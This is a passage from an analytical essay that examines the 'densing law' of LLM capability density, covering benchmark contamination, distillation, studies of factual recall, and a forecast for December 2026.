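IT之家's *面壁智能发布端侧多模态大模型MiniCPM-V 4.7，3GB内存实现13+token/s解码* (2026) reports that the 35B version of MiniCPM-V 4.7 runs on an iPhone 17 Pro Max in 3 gigabytes of memory, at over 13 tokens per second. That is less than one bit of memory per parameter, so the phone must keep most of the model in storage and load parts of it as needed. According to ModelBest, the model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. Fitting a much larger model on a phone is different from what the densing law describes, which is a small model doing the same work as a larger one.

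### How independent is the evidence?

The densing preprint lists ModelBest as an affiliation for five of its nine authors. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, the company presented its business in cars, robots, consumer electronics and aerospace, as Gasgoo reported in *WAIC 2026* (2026). When Tsinghua University announced the law, it also described the MiniCPM series as "high-capability-density models".

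The measurement also relies on MiniCPM, since both reference curves depend on MiniCPM-3 text or models, and MiniCPM-3-4B ranked near the top. This apparent circularity doesn't obviously favour MiniCPM, because better reference text makes the reference models stronger, which lowers every other model's density.

MiniCPM-3-4B's density of about 3 is harder to interpret because the model learned from the same collection of text as the reference models, so better text can't explain the difference. The likely causes are longer training, differences in design and errors in extending the reference curve. Of these, only a difference in design would clearly be the technical progress that the law is supposed to track.

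Google's Gemma-2-9B reached about the same density, so the top of the trend doesn't depend on MiniCPM alone. The Mistral comparison has less outside support because most of the evidence comes from the MiniCPM team's own tests.

The MiniCPM4 team chose the model's training settings by their effect on loss on ScalingBench, a test set that the team traces to the densing law preprint. It therefore tuned the model towards something close to the measure of density. This can't have affected the published trend, because MiniCPM4 came out after April 2025, when the journal paper's data end. It would matter if someone extended the trend with newer MiniCPM models.

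### Pruned and distilled models

A developer can shrink a large model instead of training a small one from scratch. Pruning removes the parts that seem least important, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Xiao and colleagues compared five such models with their originals: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-minitron-4B, all derived from Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both distilled from Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original.

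*Densing Law of LLMs* suggests that the other four had too little training after compression. That is hard to believe of Llama-3.2-1B, which was trained on 9 trillion tokens according to the comparison in *MiniCPM4*, nine times the amount assumed for a reference model.

The density formula itself may account for part of the result. Suppose a model follows the reference recipe exactly but trains on D tokens instead of the standard D₀, one trillion. Putting its loss into the formula for effective size gives

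$$\rho = \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{a}N^{\alpha}\right)^{-1/\alpha}, \qquad \delta = b\left(D_0^{-\beta} - D^{-\beta}\right)$$

If D is more than one trillion, δ is positive and density rises with N. With the invented constants used earlier and 15 trillion tokens, a 1B model has a density of about 5, a 3B model 11 and an 8B model 51, although all three share one recipe. A model compressed from a larger one can therefore look less dense than the original, even if the compression worked perfectly. A fairer test would compare it with a model of the same size trained from scratch at the same total cost.

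Newer models make distillation look better than the 2024 comparison did. The MiniCPM team says that Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B were all distilled from larger models. Qwen3-8B nearly equals MiniCPM4-8B, which the team trained without a teacher model. The team did, however, use other language models to write some of MiniCPM4-8B's training text. DeepSeek's R1-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on the reasoning of the much larger R1, averages 79.7 on the team's reasoning tests, against 78.0 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

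These results show that distillation can produce small models about as good as the best ones trained without it. They don't directly overturn the earlier finding, because they don't show whether the small models are denser than their teachers. ModelBest seems to have adopted distillation too. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* lists "OPD", probably short for on-policy distillation, among the final training steps. In that method, a small model generates its own answers and a larger one corrects them.

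## Do independent tests support the doubling, and can it be extended?

The doubling time is estimated from benchmark scores, and a score can rise without any improvement in the skill the test is meant to measure. The best-known cause is contamination, when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or close copies of them. A milder cause is practice. Developers may add exam-style questions to the pre-training text, rewrite other text as questions and answers, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating. But a model will outscore an equally able one that has had no such practice.

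### Equal practice for old and new models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models of 0.07B to 70B parameters. They divided them at November 2023, around the time developers' technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

$$S = k\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta M + r$$

Here S is the score, C is the pre-training computation, and r is the score from guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and k is the slope after that. M is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal training computation.

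That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on the school maths test GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, three passes through either 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards the gap on each test was about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the training, and some rose from chance level to well above it.

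The researchers also created the gap themselves. Copies of the older models that were given practice beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The researchers then changed only the format of two benchmarks on which newer models had no real lead, HellaSwag and the school science test ARC. Normally the model's answer is whichever option it rates as the most probable continuation. In the new format, the model sees four listed options and picks one, as on MMLU. With this change, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Leaked questions can't easily explain a lead that appears only when the format changes. Removing the listed options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there from 7 points to less than one.

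This matters for the densing law because MMLU is one of its five benchmarks, and the researchers report the same problem on others, including BBH and the hardest MATH problems. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study and admit that some models are "overoptimized towards benchmarks". They plan to switch to newly constructed tests, which would deal with contamination, but a model that has practised multiple-choice questions will still have an advantage on new ones.

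The study doesn't refute the law, though, because it holds training computation constant and lets parameter count vary. One of its examples even fits the law. Llama 3 8B roughly equals Llama 2 70B, which Meta released nine months earlier and trained with a similar amount of computation. That is about three halvings of size in nine months, slightly faster than the law predicts. Meta trained the smaller model on more than seven times as much text. Capability per parameter rose steeply while capability per unit of training computation hardly changed, as one would expect if developers were making smaller models match larger ones by training them longer. The pair can't test the doubling time, because the law compares models that set records for capability per parameter, and there is no evidence that Llama 2 70B did.

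Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the highest score reached at each level of training computation, which is closer to the densing law because that law is about record-setting models. When the models had equal practice, the improvement in these scores since November 2023 was only a fifth to a sixth of its original size. The densing team could likewise give each model in its own sample equal practice before calculating its density.

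How much practice explains depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) point out that the practice set for MMLU is largely reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. They also trained a 1.5B-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning collections in turn, and its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points.

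Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model is first trained on that example by reinforcement learning. It then attempts the benchmark questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer matches the one given by the majority of its attempts. Wang and Heckel tried this on a 7B maths model and on versions of it that other teams had tuned for reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. Since they all have the same number of parameters, that lead would count as a large gain in density, but it almost disappeared once all the models had received the same training. A version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 kept its advantage, so distillation seems to add something that this training doesn't.

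When developers put tuning data into pre-training, gains from familiarity with the task can show up in a base model's score too.

### Questions that practice can't answer

Li avoided much of this problem by asking about facts that a model either has stored or hasn't. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* contains 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The harder ones include when a little-known university opened and what a little-cited computer scientist works on.

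Facts like these are hard to compress because they can't be inferred from anything else. If a university opened some time between 1500 and 2025, recording the year takes about nine bits, no matter how capable the model is. In earlier experiments, models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 7B model can hold at most 14 to 28 billion bits of such facts. Reasoning is easier to compress because one compact method can solve any number of problems, and better training may find a more compact one.

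Li fitted the accuracy of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to their size and release date. When the fit leaves out release date, a model with ten times the parameters scores 14.9 percentage points higher, so one with twice the parameters scores 4.5 points higher (14.9 × log₁₀ 2). Under the densing law, 3.5 months of progress should raise accuracy as much as doubling the parameters does, so accuracy at a fixed size should rise by 1.29 points a month. The measured change was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even at the top of that interval, recall per parameter would take about 14 months to double.

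This is an average over all the models, so a few exceptional ones could still have improved. But the gap between prediction and measurement is so large that only an unusual pattern of releases could hide a doubling every 3.5 months.

The study needed checking because a coding agent did most of the planning, experiments and writing under Li's direction. Sturgeon and Chan reran an earlier version and found two serious problems. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but its code raised negative scores for a difficulty level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models most because they guess a lot. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong.

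Both problems affected Li's estimates of the size of closed models. Correcting them lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan offer the lower figure as a sign of how unreliable the method is. Li has since dropped the penalty and removed 89 flawed questions. The revised paper puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

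The finding of no trend held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out reasoning versions, removed the open models used to sort the questions by difficulty, and scored the answers with and without the floor at zero. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero, while the law predicted 0.0117 on that version of the test.

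Changes in caution are also unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. The revised scoring treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so newer models could score lower if they declined to answer more often. But the earlier scoring, which favored caution by penalizing wrong answers, also showed no improvement.

Li presents the result as a falsification of the densing law. Sturgeon and Chan disagree, arguing that the law was never meant to cover factual recall. They still think the densing paper is "very suspect", for the reasons given earlier.

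They are right that the result limits the law without refuting it, but the law isn't entirely separate from knowledge. Xiao and colleagues chose MMLU to represent knowledge-intensive tasks. If newer models do better on MMLU mainly because they handle multiple choice better, as the experiment with its format suggests, then part of the measured density growth reflects that skill rather than the knowledge MMLU is supposed to test.

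Li also estimated how fast scores on other benchmarks rose at a fixed size, using results published by developers.

| Benchmark | Open models | Monthly change at fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 30 | +1.99 |

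Scores rose fastest on tests that need the most reasoning and hardly at all on tests of plain recall. This supports the claim that reasoning capability per parameter is rising, but it doesn't establish how fast. A 3.5-month doubling time would fit these scores only if doubling a model's size added about 2 points on MMLU and 7 on GPQA Diamond. The actual gain depends on the model's starting score, because models near the top of the scale have less room to improve. Some of the rise on GPQA may also come from models reasoning at length before they answer, which capability density doesn't account for.

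### Similar rates for different things

Results from Meta and from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show growth rates close to the densing law's but do not confirm its claim about parameters. Press coverage in April 2026 presented them as confirmation. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and a model may manage longer tasks because it is bigger. Meta's result concerned the computation needed for training, which can fall without the finished model getting any smaller.

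*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a LessWrong post, warns against the same mistake with three well-known estimates of progress in efficiency. Epoch AI's estimate, a halving time of 8 months, and the 6 months given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are about training. The 7.5 months from Gundlach and colleagues is about the cost of running a model, so the similar numbers don't show that the three estimates agree. The post argues that both training figures are misleading and that the figure for running cost is about right.

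The third is also the closest to the densing law, although it is based on prices. The post attributes it mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and they pass thresholds that used to require a bigger model. The author claims no expertise and doesn't measure how much distillation contributes, but the explanation fits the one tuned model that kept its lead in Wang and Heckel's comparison. If this explanation is right, density will keep growing only if someone keeps building better large models.

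### A forecast for December 2026

The journal paper's data end in April 2025. At 3.5 months per doubling, maximum density should have doubled 5.7 times in the 20 months from then to December 2026, growing by a factor of about 52. A 1.3B-parameter model should now be able to match a 70B model that had record density in April 2025. Other doubling times give very different sizes.

| Doubling time | Basis | Size needed in December 2026 |
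|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | Densing law, preprint | 1.0B |
| 3.5 months | Densing law, journal version | 1.3B |
| 7.5 months | Gundlach and colleagues, cost of running open models | 11B |
| 8 months | ModelBest's slides | 12B |
| 14 months | Obscure facts, top of Li's interval | 26B |

A clean test would compare a base model of about 1.3B parameters with a 70B base model from early 2025, on the same fresh questions and after equal practice. A suitable 70B model would be hard to find because the largest models are rarely the densest, and beating an ordinary one would prove less than the forecast claims.

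Among the models discussed above, MiniCPM5-2B, released in September 2026, comes closest to testing the forecast. If it was at record density, the law implies that its 2.5B parameters should match a record-density 70B model from about April or May 2025. Its best independent result is a win over Gemma-4-12B, which is more recent than that 70B model would be but less than a fifth of its size, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

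The forecast will also probably hold better on some tests than others. A 1.3B model has its best chance on older benchmarks, whose formats developers have had years to practise. Its performance on harder reasoning tests is less certain, because a small model may need to write much more text to get the same answer. It should fail badly on obscure facts, where a model with 1/52 of the parameters would score about 26 points lower by Li's fit.

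### How long can it last?

Xiao and colleagues expect investment to keep density growing, because better models bring benefits that attract more money and researchers. They add that models capable of doing research on their own might find new ways to raise density, which could speed up its growth. This is a reasonable argument for continued progress, but it doesn't imply any particular rate, since investment could keep rising while each further doubling of density became harder.

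Training text, one of the main sources of growth so far, is getting harder to add. The amount used grew almost elevenfold in the 14 months from Llama-1 to Llama-3, but a year later Qwen3 was trained on only 2.4 times as much as Llama-3. Filtering can make each token more useful, as MiniCPM4 showed, but a developer who filters for benchmark results may remove the obscure facts that Li's questions test.

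Other sources of improvement are also limited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the switch to the Transformer design that nearly all language models now use, add up to less than a factor of ten. Adjustments to software and hardware can't compound forever either, because a chip can't be more than fully used. These limits suggest that much of any future growth in density would have to come from data and distillation, though they concern training efficiency and so don't cap density directly.

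Saturated benchmarks make density harder to measure, but they don't stop it from rising. The space needed to store facts is a firmer limit. Li divides a model's parameters into those that hold facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can shrink the last two groups, but the first must stay large enough to hold the model's facts. As developers compress the other two, facts take up a larger share of the model, so further improvements in reasoning can save fewer parameters.

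If the forecast held at 3.5 months per doubling, the equivalent of that 70B model would need 0.12B parameters in December 2027, less than half of what MiniCPM-2.4B uses for its embeddings alone. A year later it would need about 11 million, enough to store 3 to 6 megabytes of facts. A model that searches the web could manage with fewer stored facts, and such a model may be enough for a phone. But its score would depend partly on the search engine, whose size the density formula leaves out.
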